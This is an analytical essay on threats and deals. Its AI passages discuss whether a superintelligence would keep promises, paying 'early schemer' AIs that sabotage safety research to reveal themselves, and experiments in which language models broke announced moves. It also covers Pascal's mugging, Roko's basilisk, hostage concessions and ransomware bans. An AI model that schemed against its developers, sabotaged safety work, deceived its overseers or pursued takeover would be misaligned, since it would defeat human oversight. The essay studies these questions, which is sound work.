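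**Nobody could punish a superintelligence that controlled the world for breaking its promises.** Keeping them would leave it with less, because it would have to give people a share of its resources. The essay compares this to European powers that broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist.

**People can't tell an AI that will keep its promise from one that won't.** Suppose an AI's developers have a reckless rival who is two months away from building another AI that would destroy both humanity and the first AI. The first AI has a strong reason to want a deal. But even if it could bind itself, its developers couldn't distinguish it from an AI that was lying, or one that was sincere but wrong about what it would do later. It might offer them tools for reading its mind, but they would have no way to know whether the tools worked.

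The essay illustrates this last premise with used cars. A working car is worth $10,000 to you and a broken one nothing. A salesman wants $8,000 for a car and says that it works. If you can't tell good cars from bad ones, you should buy only if you think he is more than 80 per cent likely to be telling the truth. If nine salesmen in ten were honest with every customer, buying would be a good bet, with an expected gain of $1,000. But the essay supposes that most salesmen can tell whether a customer knows about cars, and offer broken cars to those who don't. The chance of getting a working car then depends on the buyer's ability to check it.

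Under the first two premises, the AI has no motive to keep its word. It would still have a reason to make itself trustworthy to win its release if people could recognise a trustworthy AI and would release no other kind. The premise about detection rules out such recognition. If people would release any AI that made the right promises, it could make them without becoming trustworthy.

The essay also says that a weaker AI may keep its deals, especially if its developers have trained it to talk like an honourable person. But it treats the superintelligence that AI might become as a different person, who isn't bound by what the earlier one said, just as most adults don't feel obliged to keep promises they made when they were four. A perfect lie detector therefore wouldn't solve the problem, because it could show only that the AI meant what it said at the time.

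The essay's argument is about a deal with an indifferent AI, whereas a coercer makes threats and may be malevolent. The AI in the essay promises a reward, like the indifferent kidnapper who offers to return half the ransom. A promise merely to spare people would take fewer resources to keep, unless sparing them used up land or energy that the AI wanted for something else. Malice would give the AI another reason to break either promise, and it wouldn't make it easier to punish the AI or discern its intentions.

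### Dealing with an AI before it is dominant

Some replies avoid the premise about punishment by proposing deals with AIs that aren't yet powerful enough to ignore people. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, is about AIs that secretly work against their developers but have at most about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI expects its developers to replace it soon with a more capable one, which may not share its goals. It might therefore prefer a modest payment from humans to a small chance of gaining that control.

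In their proposal, the developers would ask the AI to reveal that it is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with theirs, and to stop sabotaging their safety research. In return, they would donate money to a foundation that represents the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had tools good enough to judge from the AI's records whether it had kept its side of the deal. The AI would have a stake in people remaining in control, since it would be paid only if they did.

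This arrangement shifts much of the problem of trust to the AI, which does its part before it receives most of the payment and so has to worry about whether people will pay. Redwood Research calls human credibility the central bottleneck, and suggests that the foundation would help because the AI wouldn't have to rely on the company that built it. The proposal doesn't refute the essay, and concedes that a powerful AI with large ambitions would ignore the offer and try to take over.

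In *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AI*, Lukas Finnveden illustrates how much distrust could reduce the value of an offer. Suppose people sincerely offer an AI half of all future resources. There might be a 50 per cent chance that they would follow through, and the AI might halve the value of the offer again because it can't be sure that the evidence it sees is real. The offer is then worth an eighth of future resources to the AI, which might be just enough to dissuade it from a takeover attempt with a 10 per cent chance of success. Finnveden is hesitant about offering so much. He is more optimistic if AIs have different goals from one another, because they would find it hard to trust each other too, and people might be able to make a better offer than a rival AI. He advises against trying to threaten or punish AIs into behaving well.

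The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to hold property and make contracts. *Beyond Control: The Strategic Case for AI Rights* summarizes their work. They think a bare promise of peace between people and AIs would be fragile, and that repeated trade would give both sides more to lose from conflict. Trade also bears on the premise about punishment, since an AI that attacked its trading partners would lose their business. But that loss would matter to the AI only while people still had something it wanted and couldn't simply take.

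### Buying what people can check

Developers who can't read an AI's intentions can also avoid relying on its word. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* separates what people can check at once from what they can check only later, if ever. An AI that has secretly been sabotaging safety research could point out examples, which its developers could check immediately. They would find it much harder to judge whether the AI was doing its best on a difficult research problem, and harder still to verify a promise not to take over, because the AI might be holding something back for later. The post therefore favours buying evidence of misalignment, and says people have underrated the problem of promises they can't soon verify.

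This does not challenge the essay's premise about detection, but it makes the premise matter less. It also helps with the distinction between an AI and its successor, since a later system can't take back evidence that people already have. For longer deals, the post raises the possibility that the AI's values might drift until it no longer felt bound, and suggests smaller agreements that people could renew from time to time.

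A coercer's target can do this with only part of what it wants, because nobody can deliver years of being left alone in advance.

### Could an AI have honour of its own?

*Honorable AI* challenges the premise about honour. It imagines an agent that never lies and can change itself into one that will carry out a chosen plan. Someone offers this agent its freedom and half the universe if it will protect humanity, and asks whether it accepts. The agent prefers the deal to staying locked up but can't falsely say yes, so it first changes itself into one that will keep the deal, then truthfully accepts. The post considers such agents rare among possible minds, but much more common than ones that happen to share human values.

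The post acknowledges that dishonest agents would also say yes, so people would have to find or make an honourable AI before offering it the deal. It supposes that learning to do this might take about a century of work. Even if the post is right that an AI can be honourable, its plan still depends on telling honourable AIs from the rest. The post also notes that an agent able to bind itself this way might be vulnerable to a kidnapper who made it promise half its income for life, so it would need a policy of rejecting unfair demands.

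Experiments on language models provide some evidence about whether current AIs keep their word. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models six simple games in which each player announces a move and then makes one. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6 per cent of cases, mostly without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. But the researchers wrote the announcements themselves so that every model faced the same choices, and departing from an announcement that someone else wrote is not much like breaking a promise.

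In a second study, *When Agents Lie* (2026), the models made their own announcements. Groups of five played each game for ten rounds. In every round each model first wrote a private plan, then announced a move to the others, then chose what to do. When all five players were copies of the same model, how often they broke their word depended heavily on the game:

| Model | Lowest rate of broken announcements | Highest rate |
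|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 61.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

In one game, five diners split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order an expensive meal at the others' expense. Claude broke every announcement in the first round, but only 6 per cent in the second and between 12 and 28 per cent after that. GPT-5.2 broke at least 90 per cent throughout. In another game, where everyone suffers unless one player volunteers to take a loss, GPT-5.2 became less honest as the rounds went on.

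The Llama players usually announced that they would order the expensive meal but then ordered the cheap one, which left everyone better off, so a broken announcement wasn't always a betrayal.

None of these models reliably did what it announced in all six games, which fits the essay's doubts about built-in honour. But the models gave up nothing by making announcements and were not bound by them, so they may have treated them as part of the game rather than as promises. The results also concern the weaker kind of AI, and the essay already accepts that this kind might keep some deals.

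People could sometimes foresee a betrayal by reading a model's private plans. In the games where models broke their announcements most often, over 90 per cent of the broken announcements followed a written plan to break them. But when GPT-5.2 played the volunteering game, only 4.5 per cent of the announcements it broke could be predicted from its plans. Shi and colleagues also caution that what a model writes may not reflect the process that produces its behaviour.

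## Should one obey a threatening agent that may not exist?

A family that receives a ransom note knows that somebody wrote it, even if they don't trust the writer. Philosophers have also discussed threats from agents that may not exist, such as a stranger who says he is a wizard, a god with strict rules about belief, or a machine that nobody has built yet. The target can't check such an agent's record or ask it for collateral, and often has to guess what it wants.

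The condition for complying, (p − q)H > c, still applies, but p and q now each depend on two things. Let e be the probability that the agent exists and has the power to carry out the threat. If it does exist, let r be the chance that it harms people who refuse it, and s the chance that it harms people who obey. Then p is er and q is es, so complying is better only if

e(r − s)H > c

An enormous H can make up for a tiny e, but it can't make up for an r − s of zero.

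### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes. 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger again.

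Even if the stranger is almost certainly lying, there is a small chance the threat is real, and multiplying that chance by 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths still seems to give an expected loss far greater than five dollars.

The probability also doesn't shrink as fast as the threat grows. Yudkowsky was thinking of Solomonoff induction, which halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra binary digit in the shortest program that describes it. If adding a third arrow to 3↑↑3 lengthens the program by ten digits, the probability falls by a factor of about a thousand, while the number of victims rises from 7.6 trillion to a number too large to write out.

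Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of "rationality" than pay, but he couldn't say where the calculation went wrong, and he worried about an AI that followed it literally.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) replaced the threat with a promise of reward. A mugger has forgotten his gun, so he promises the mathematician Blaise Pascal that if he hands over his wallet now, he will get back several times its value tomorrow. Pascal refuses. The mugger then claims to have magic powers. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has them and would use them to keep any promise he made. The ten livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The offer has an expected value of 100 happy days in exchange for one, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

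Pascal had given a better answer earlier in the conversation. He thought there might be one chance in 1,000 of getting back 100 livres, but a much smaller chance of getting back 20,000. If the chance falls in proportion to the size of the promise, a bigger promise is worth no more than a small one. For example, one chance in 1,000 of 100 livres and one chance in 200,000 of 20,000 livres are each worth a tenth of a livre. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, points out that the mugger never objects to this reasoning. Instead, before saying how much he will offer, he asks Pascal for a single probability that covers every promise, however extravagant. Once Pascal has named one, the mugger then only has to choose a large enough number.

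Bostrom's mugger promises Pascal extra happy days of life in return for his wallet. Being able to create those days without effort wouldn't give the mugger a reason to keep his promise, and Pascal tells him that his conduct that evening hasn't inspired confidence in his honesty. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues that a policy of ignoring all blackmail would deal with Yudkowsky's mugger, who makes a threat, but the policy doesn't cover Bostrom's mugger because he offers a reward.

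### Does paying make the harm less likely?

Paying Yudkowsky's mugger is justified only if r is larger than s. Some commenters on Yudkowsky's post asked why it should be. One observed that the stranger might kill the people even if he got his five dollars, or spare them even if he didn't. Another compared the threat with the possibility that typing "QWERTYUIOP" causes a disaster in some world outside our own. Nobody avoids typing those letters, since for all we know typing them is just as likely to prevent a disaster.

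One reply was that the stranger has said what he will do, and people keep their word more often than chance would predict. That is a fair reason to take an ordinary mugger seriously, but this one claims not to be an ordinary person. If he is telling the truth, experience with people may be a poor guide to what he will do. If he isn't, he has already told an outrageous lie to get money.

The demand also makes more sense coming from a fraud than from a real wizard, since someone with power over more lives than there are atoms in the known universe has little use for five dollars. If the wizard is real, he probably wants something other than money. He may be testing whether people give in to threats, in which case he might spare the victims if the target refuses. He may be amusing himself and plan to kill them whatever the target does. Or he may mean exactly what he said. So even a target who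 takes the claim of magic powers seriously has learned very little about r − s.

The size of the number doesn't help distinguish a wizard from a fraud either, because both can add another arrow just as easily. It is therefore cheap talk in the sense used earlier.

### Gods with opposite rules

People have had much the same argument about Pascal's wager, from which the mugging takes its name. Pascal argued that if God exists, believing in him brings an infinite reward, while the stake is finite. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, so it is rational to try to believe even if God probably doesn't exist.

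The usual reply is the many-gods objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, Denis Diderot wrote in 1746 that an imam could reason the same way. J. L. Mackie added that the church offering salvation might be that of the Anabaptists, the Mormons or the worshippers of Odin. James Cargile showed how easy it is to invent more candidates by imagining, for every number, a god who likes contemplating that number more than doing anything else.

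Most of these gods compete for the same worship, but Martin (1983), in *Pascal's Wager as an Argument for Not Believing in God*, imagined one that doesn't want to be worshipped. His Perverse Master punishes anyone who believes in any supernatural being, including the Master himself, and rewards anyone who believes in none.

| | Believe in God | Believe in no god |
|---|---|---|
| God exists | Infinite reward | Infinite punishment |
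| The Perverse Master exists | Infinite punishment | Infinite reward |
| Neither exists | Small loss | Small gain |

Martin argued that the infinite rewards and punishments cancel, which leaves only the bottom row, where not believing is better. If someone proposes another god to upset this balance, a further god can be proposed to offset it. A god who rewards everybody, or punishes everybody, makes no difference to the choice, for the same reason that sadists made no difference to whether a target should pay.

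The infinities don't strictly cancel, because infinity minus infinity has no definite value, but the idea works with large finite numbers. Here H is the gap between the reward and the punishment, and p − q is the probability of a god who punishes disbelief minus the probability of one who punishes belief. This is the earlier formula for a target that doesn't know which type of coercer it faces.

Put this way, Martin's argument has an obvious gap, because being able to imagine the Perverse Master doesn't make him as likely as God. If H is 100 million, the loss from believing is 20, and the probabilities of God and the Perverse Master are three in a million and one in a million respectively, believing has an expected advantage of 180. If the probabilities are swapped, believing is worse by 220.

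Pascal's defenders have argued that his God is more likely to exist than the alternatives. Jeff Jordan dismisses some of the stranger gods because no tradition supports them. William Lycan and George Schlesinger argue that an absolutely perfect being is a simpler hypothesis than its rivals, much as scientists prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. These are the right kind of argument because they concern which god is more probable. But a tradition is evidence if it began with an actual encounter with a god, whereas if somebody made it up, the number of people who later believed it adds nothing.

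### When the possibilities don't quite cancel

Yudkowsky had anticipated the cancelling argument. He wrote that if the tiny probabilities were not exactly equal, the difference between them would dominate the decision. This seems right. A stranger who says "pay or I'll kill them" is probably at least slightly more likely to kill them if he isn't paid, and with 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, a slight difference is enough to favor paying.

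But if a difference that small can decide whether to pay, so can many others. The stranger might be a tester who punishes people for giving in. The five dollars might be needed tomorrow for a more powerful wizard. Going home by a different street might please or offend some being that nobody has thought of. In each case, the calculation multiplies a huge stake by a probability that no one can estimate, and no one can even say whether the result favours acting or not acting. The calculation therefore doesn't clearly favour paying, and it would be just as unhelpful for ordinary decisions.

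One possible solution is to limit how bad an outcome can be, which economists call bounded utility. If the worst possible outcome is a trillion times as bad as losing five dollars, the target should pay only if doing so lowers the risk by more than one in a trillion. The opposite possibilities then need to cancel only to within a trillionth, which is easy to believe when the threat relies on a claim about magic. The drawback is that someone with bounded utility must be almost indifferent between a catastrophe near the limit and one a million times larger. Many people would find that hard to accept, particularly if the larger catastrophe kills a million times as many people.

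Another response is to ignore very small probabilities altogether. People do this all the time, and it lets one refuse both muggers. But small risks add up. A driver who ignores any risk below one in a million would ignore a one in 10 million chance of dying on each trip, even though the chance of dying over 10,000 trips is about one in 1,000. The rule also treats risks just above and just below the threshold very differently, and nobody has a good reason for setting the threshold in one place rather than another.

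A suggestion by the economist Robin Hanson bears more directly on p − q. He suggested that the number of people who get hurt has little to do with what a random person claims to be able to bring about. In one version of this idea, the probability of the claim falls in proportion to the number of victims. If paying the stranger has a one in a billion chance of saving one person, it has a one in a billion billion chance of saving a billion people. Paying then saves a billionth of a life on average, whatever number the stranger names, so a target who pays five dollars is spending five billion dollars per life. Yudkowsky later objected that someone who reasoned this way would have to keep doubting that they could affect so many people even after seeing overwhelming evidence that they could.

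*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story. A friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his expected utilities, and they discuss how much this would help him plan against future muggings. The advice is sensible for anyone whose estimate of p − q could easily have the wrong sign.

Each of these proposals has awkward consequences, and philosophers haven't found a rule for tiny probabilities that avoids them. But even without solving the general puzzle, a target can ask the mugger why paying would make anyone safer.

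### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky had founded, about a superintelligent and otherwise benevolent future AI. Because the AI would do so much good, it would want to exist as soon as possible. It might therefore have committed itself to punishing people who had known about the risks to humanity's survival but hadn't given all their spare income to reducing them. People who foresaw this would give more, and the AI would arrive sooner. In the version that later became famous, the AI punishes anyone who knew it might exist and didn't help to create it.

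Roko meant this as a reason not to build such an AI. The name "Roko's basilisk" comes from a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because hearing the argument supposedly put a person at risk.

People on the forum broadly rejected the argument. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years, which made it famous and led many outsiders to assume that the forum's members believed the argument. He later explained that he had thought Roko's scenario was obviously wrong, but had feared someone might find a variant that worked.

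A future AI can't threaten people today, so the argument depends on prediction. Suppose that people today could work out exactly how the AI would decide, as programs can when they read each other's code. If they saw that it would punish those who hadn't helped, they would have a reason to help. An AI disposed to punish would then get more help than one that wasn't, even though it would do nothing until long after the help had arrived.

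The main objection is that once the AI exists, it gains nothing by punishing people. They have already helped or not, and punishing them would use up resources without changing that. In the terms used earlier, it is an indifferent coercer in a single encounter, so its threat isn't credible. A benevolent AI would have even less reason to carry out the threat, since it would dislike the harm.

Some decision theories do allow an agent to carry out a plan because others predicted that it would. Yudkowsky argued that the basilisk fails even under these theories. The AI does best if people believe the threat and help, and it then punishes no one. It would have a reason to follow through only if people could tell an AI that was going to punish them from one that only let them believe it would. That would take very detailed knowledge of a machine that doesn't exist yet, and Yudkowsky wrote that nobody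 on Earth had it.

The AI's promise to spare those who helped is believable, even though sparing them wouldn't bring it any more help either. Sparing people takes no effort, and a benevolent AI would want to do it anyway. But the promise is worthless, because people who didn't help would be equally safe. Both p and q are about zero, so nobody has a reason to obey.

A promise of reward is different from a threat, but the same objection would apply. If the AI had offered its helpers a fortune, it would have no further use for them once it existed. A benevolent AI might still be generous, but presumably to everyone.

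### A malevolent version

The main objection fails if the agent enjoys punishing people, since its threat is then as credible as any other sadist's.

But the agent would enjoy harming its helpers too. If it has a one in 1,000 chance of existing and would harm everyone it could reach, then p and q are both 0.001, and a person who gives up everything to help it faces the same risk as one who does nothing. Helping may even increase the risk. A kidnapper already exists when he is paid, but helping to build this agent would make it more likely to exist. If enough people helped to raise the chance to two in 1,000, they would double the danger to everyone, including themselves. One person's help would also increase the danger, but by much less.

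Obedience makes sense only if the agent would have a reason to spare its helpers. It could be spiteful only towards people who refused, but a general taste for harm gives no reason to expect that. It could treat its first helpers well to attract more, but this would protect them only while it needed recruits. It couldn't have put up collateral, since it didn't exist when the helpers were deciding. Its builders could perhaps design it to spare them, but if they could control its aims that precisely, they could also leave out the malevolence.

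The agent hasn't made a promise, either. A kidnapper may be lying when he makes a promise, but he does make it. Here, the people who thought of the agent made up both the threat and the assurance, so even a sadistic agent that always kept its promises would have no promise to keep here.

### Rival machines

If one imaginary AI can make demands, so can others. One might punish people who didn't help to create it, while another with opposing goals might punish those who did. Helping the first AI would then protect someone from it but put them in danger from the second, and doing nothing would do the reverse. People discussing the basilisk have proposed various such rivals, including an AI whose purpose is to prevent the basilisk from existing.

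The rivals could also compete for help. B might ask for less than A, and a third machine might ask for almost nothing and offer a reward as well. If they all kept their promises, people would do best to help the most generous one. But a deceptive machine could make a better offer than any honest one, because it would never have to honor it.

As with the gods, A and B need not be equally likely. Far more people have heard of A, which makes its demand easier to guess, and a defender of the basilisk could argue that this makes A the natural choice for an AI that wants to exploit what people expect. But A is famous because of a deleted forum post, which is no evidence about what anyone will build or what it will want. A future AI that had read the post would still need a reason to carry out the threat.

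### What would have to be true

Obeying a threatening agent that may not exist would be rational only if several things were all true. The agent would have to be likely enough to exist, and able to find out who had obeyed it. People would have to know what it wanted. It would need a reason to harm those who refused, even after the fact, and a reason to spare those who obeyed. Obeying would also have to protect people more than it endangered them by exposing them to agents with opposite demands and by helping this one come into existence.

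Suppose there is one chance in 100 that some powerful future agent will take an interest in who helped it, and that 2.1 per cent of such agents would harm only those who refused, while 2 per cent would harm only those who obeyed. Obeying then lowers the risk of harm by one in 100,000. If obeying means a loss of 20 units, it is justified only if the threatened harm is greater than two million units. If the two percentages are swapped, obeying raises the risk by the same amount, and a greater harm is a stronger reason to refuse. Nobody can estimate either percentage to anywhere near a tenth of a percentage point.

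## If the coercer would keep its word, is it then rational to comply?

Fear of betrayal is one reason to refuse a coercer. Another is that paying encourages more threats. These reasons can conflict, because a coercer that reliably spares people who pay is safer to pay but also makes more money from its threats.

The most a target should pay is (p − q)H, the expected harm that paying avoids. With H = 100 and p = 0.8, that is 80 if the coercer never betrays anyone who pays, and 30 if it betrays half of them. Suppose each threat costs the coercer 20 in effort and risk of arrest, and it demands the most a target would pay. A coercer that never betrays payers breaks even when 25 per cent of its targets pay, while one that betrays half of them needs about 67 per cent to pay. A coercer that betrayed more than 60 per cent of payers would lose money even if everyone paid. Betrayal therefore harms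 people who pay, but it also protects people the coercer might otherwise have threatened, because it makes extortion less profitable.

The present target doesn't always do better with a reliable coercer than with a treacherous one. If both demand 20, the target expects to lose 20 by paying the reliable one and 70 by paying the treacherous one. But if the reliable coercer demands 80, the target loses 80 by paying, the same as its expected loss from refusing. If the treacherous coercer demands 30, the target's expected loss from paying is also 80, with 30 in money and 50 in harm.

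Paying can also be good for the target and bad for everyone else. Suppose the reliable coercer asks for 20, and paying reduces the target's expected loss by 60. If her payment encourages the coercer to threaten four more people, who also pay, they lose 80 in total. *Factors of extortion scenarios* contrasts this with successful bargaining, which doesn't give anyone else a reason to harm you. The coercer may also threaten the same target again, which is why Sechser thought weak states resist strong ones.

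### A policy of never paying

Governments face hostage-takers repeatedly, so they have more reason than a single family to think about later threats. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit in advance to never negotiating. The usual argument for doing so is that people will stop taking hostages if they can't gain from it.

Sandler and Arce (2003) explain in *Terrorism & game theory* that a government's pledge to refuse concessions works only under four conditions, and they doubt each of them. Hostage-takers must believe the pledge, and they must have nothing to gain except concessions. The government must know beforehand what it will lose by refusing, and security must be good enough to stop hostage-takers from capturing anyone.

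In Lapan and Sandler's model, the government first decides how much to spend on security, which determines how likely an attempt to take hostages is to fail. The group then decides whether to try. If it captures hostages, it either wins concessions or gets nothing.

Suppose a failed attempt is worth −10 to the group, holding hostages and getting nothing is worth −5, and winning concessions is worth 30. If 40 per cent of attempts fail and the group is sure the government will refuse, an attempt has an expected value of −7, so the group doesn't make one. If it thinks there is an even chance of concessions, the expected value is 3.5, so it makes the attempt. It will do so whenever it thinks the chance of concessions is above one in three.

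A government also makes its pledge not to concede before it knows who the hostages will be. Suppose it rates the loss from conceding at 50, including the harm of encouraging other groups. It would refuse if it rated the loss of the hostages at 30, but concede if it rated that loss at 90. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, because whoever makes it will sometimes want to abandon it later. Sandler and Arce cite Israel, which was prepared to trade prisoners for the schoolchildren whom gunmen seized at Maalot in 1974, and the Reagan administration, which traded arms for three American hostages in 1985 and 1986. They suggest that only something like a constitutional amendment, or a heavy punishment for conceding, could stop a government from going back on its pledge.

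The government's pledge not to concede is easier to keep if the hostage-takers are treacherous. Suppose the government rates the loss of the hostages at 90 and the loss from conceding at 50. Suppose also that the hostages will certainly die if it refuses, but conceding saves them only half the time. Conceding then avoids an expected loss of 45, which is less than the 50 the government would lose by conceding, so it refuses.

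### Do concessions lead to more kidnappings?

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, compared three groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. Using a statistical model that allows the underlying rate of kidnapping to change abruptly, they estimated that terrorists' negotiating successes encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries. For 1978–2013, the range was 26 to 57 per cent. They found that terrorist casualties generally didn't reduce kidnappings, and attributed this to the dominance of religious fundamentalist groups.

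These figures support the case for refusing, but the effect of concessions is hard to isolate because a group strong enough to win them may also be strong enough to kidnap more people.

Critics also question the older evidence that refusing works. In 1973, Palestinian gunmen in Khartoum killed two American diplomats and a Belgian diplomat soon after President Nixon had publicly refused to give in. According to HSToday's *A 50-Year-Old Terrorist Innovation Is Still Creating Life-and-Death Dramas*, those deaths "sealed the no-concessions policy in blood". A later decline in Latin American kidnappings made the policy look successful, but it came as governments destroyed the groups responsible, often brutally. Embassy takeovers became less common partly because embassies had become much harder to enter.

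*Four Myths About Ransoms* argues that most terrorist groups take hostages mainly for intimidation and propaganda, and ask for money later as a "Plan B". The Islamic State held 17 hostages in Syria for many months before demanding any ransom for them. It then reportedly asked for 100 million euros for the American journalist James Foley, which suggests it wasn't very interested in being paid. Refusing to pay would do little to discourage a group like that from taking hostages.

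Even if concessions do encourage kidnapping, refusing could still cost more lives. Suppose that a country which always refuses has ten kidnappings a year, and six of the hostages die. If it conceded, there might be 75 per cent more kidnappings, or 17.5 a year on average. If the kidnappers then killed 10 per cent of the hostages, fewer than two would die each year. If they killed half, almost nine would die. With these numbers, conceding saves lives only if the kidnappers kill fewer than about 34 per cent of the hostages after getting what they asked for. (This leaves out anyone the group kills with the help of the ransom money.)

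Private negotiators pay ransoms but try to limit how much this encourages further kidnapping. *The Price of a Life*, a book chapter on kidnap insurance, calls this "ransom discipline". Unusually large ransoms can set off a cycle of more kidnappings and higher demands, so negotiators try to convince kidnappers that the family has run out of money. A coercer that spends 20 on each threat loses money if every target pays 15, just as it would if too few paid 80. But the family has to hold out long enough to be convincing, and the hostage remains in danger until then.

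### Banning ransomware payments

A company under attack may have good reason to pay even if companies as a whole would be better off if none paid. A legal ban can change that by making payment more costly for the victim.

In December 2026 the British government announced plans to ban ransomware payments by public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and councils, and by operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) says the ban would deter criminals, who would have less to gain from attacking organisations that can't pay. The government's older advice against paying relied on the risk of betrayal. In *Cybercrime*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Hanson (2025) explained that victims have no guarantee of getting what they pay for. That risk gives victims a self-interested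 reason to refuse, but the ban would also stop victims who would gain by paying.

The ban is not yet law. The government intends to include it in the National Security Bill, but it gave no timetable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms*. Organisations that break the ban would face penalties including fines, according to Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026). The ban would also cover attacks in which criminals only steal data and threaten to publish it. Victims would lose less from that part of the ban, because they can't check whether criminals have kept a promise to delete stolen data.

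The government originally proposed going further by making victims outside the ban get permission before paying, according to *Assessing UK Ransomware Policy* (2025) by RUSI, a London defence think tank. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, found no mention of that plan in the December announcement. Instead, medium and large organisations would have to report attacks within 72 hours, and victims would disclose payments only after making them.

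The ban will deter attackers only if they know which victims can't pay. Martin reports that the government won't publish a full list of the infrastructure operators the ban covers, for security reasons, and that a spokesperson didn't respond when asked how it would deter attackers who don't know which operators are covered. Gangs would probably recognise a hospital or a school, but many of them attack whatever they can get into. Some participants at RUSI's workshop thought British victims were probably less than a tenth of the world total. If they are 5 per cent and the ban covers a fifth of them, a gang that attacked at random and had been collecting equally from all its victims would lose 1 per cent of its income.

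If gangs do choose their victims more carefully, they may attack private companies instead. Computer Weekly's *Ransomware bans won’t stop ransomware. Resilience might* makes this objection and adds that a hospital locked out of its patient records could have to choose between breaking the law and letting people come to harm. A law makes refusal more believable than a promise does, but officials might still face pressure to make an exception.

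Help Net Security, citing figures from the analysis firm Chainalysis, reports that fewer than 30 per cent of victims paid in 2025, the lowest rate on record. Gangs still collected around $820 million. Extortion can remain profitable even when most victims refuse to pay, if attacks are cheap and ransoms are large.

### When the threat has already arrived

Causal decision theory recommends the action whose effects will be best. A target that follows it will comply with a threat it has already received if complying will leave it better off, because refusing can no longer prevent that threat.

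Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares developed, an agent asks which way of making decisions would have the best results, including its effect on anyone who predicts what the agent will do. If a coercer can predict that a target will refuse, it has less reason to threaten that target.

Suppose a reliable coercer spends 20 on each threat, demands 50, and inflicts a loss of 80 on anyone who refuses after being threatened. If it can predict perfectly who will comply, it threatens all of those people and no one else, so each complier loses 50 and refusers lose nothing. If its predictions are sometimes wrong and it threatens 10 per cent of refusers, they lose 8 on average. Refusers do better than compliers on average unless the coercer threatens more than 62.5 per cent of them.

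The theories differ on what a refuser should do if she is threatened anyway. She now expects to lose 80 by refusing and 50 by paying, so under causal decision theory she should pay. Functional decision theory implies that she should refuse, because the coercer looks for people who would pay at this point. A critic can reply that this does not help someone the coercer has already threatened.

In practice, the theories disagree in only some cases. A causal reasoner also refuses if other coercers are watching and refusing would benefit her enough later. Before any threat arrives, she may also want to bind herself to refuse, as the government does in Lapan and Sandler's model. The theories clearly differ only if she hasn't bound herself and refusing will have no useful effects later. Even then, the case for refusing under functional decision theory depends on the coercer having predicted how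 she in particular would decide. Most kidnappers know very little about how a particular family makes decisions and probably rely on how families usually behave, so her own disposition would have little influence on whether they threatened her.

In *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, Samin (2024) argues that it is never a good idea to threaten an agent that follows logical decision theory, the family of theories that includes this one. A commenter on the post objects that coercers can reason the same way. A target may decide to refuse whatever the coercer does, hoping that coercers will give up, but a coercer may likewise decide to threaten whatever the target does. If both stick to their policies, the coercer carries out the threat. The commenter thinks there may be reasons to expect targets to win, such as their ability to cooperate with one another, but also reasons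 to expect the opposite. Another commenter recalled Yudkowsky saying that finding a precise mathematical version of the theory was an open problem, so it isn't possible simply to calculate who would win.

Someone who refuses threats can also still heed some warnings. If a homeowner stops paying the mortgage, the bank will repossess the house to recover its money, and would do so even if this never persuaded anyone else to pay. Samin agrees that the bank's warning isn't a threat in the relevant sense. Refusing to pay wouldn't discourage the bank, and the owner would lose the house.

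### Giving in some of the time

Samin proposes giving in to threats, but only with a probability low enough that making them isn't worthwhile. He takes the idea from a story by Yudkowsky about dividing money or sweets. One player proposes how to share $10, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing.

A second player who thinks an even split of the $10 is fair can sometimes accept a smaller offer instead of always rejecting it. If the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6, the second player can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then averages slightly less than the $5 he would get from a fair offer, and the second player still gets $4 most of the time. An offer of $1 would leave the proposer with $9, so the probability of accepting it has to be below 5/9.

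Samin applies the same method to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In his example, a fair agreement is worth 2 to each driver. A driver who refuses to swerve gets 5 if the other one swerves, and a crash is worth −100. Even if the other driver gives in 97 per cent of the time, refusing to swerve is worth only 1.85 on average, so the small risk of a crash makes the threat less profitable than a fair agreement.

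To make threats unprofitable for the coercer that spends 20 on each one and asks for 50, a target would have to pay less than 40 per cent of the time. If it pays with probability 0.39, the coercer collects 19.5 on average. If the coercer threatens it anyway, the target's expected loss is about 68, compared with 80 if it always refused. This is the break-even calculation from earlier, except that a single target varies its response instead of some targets paying and others refusing.

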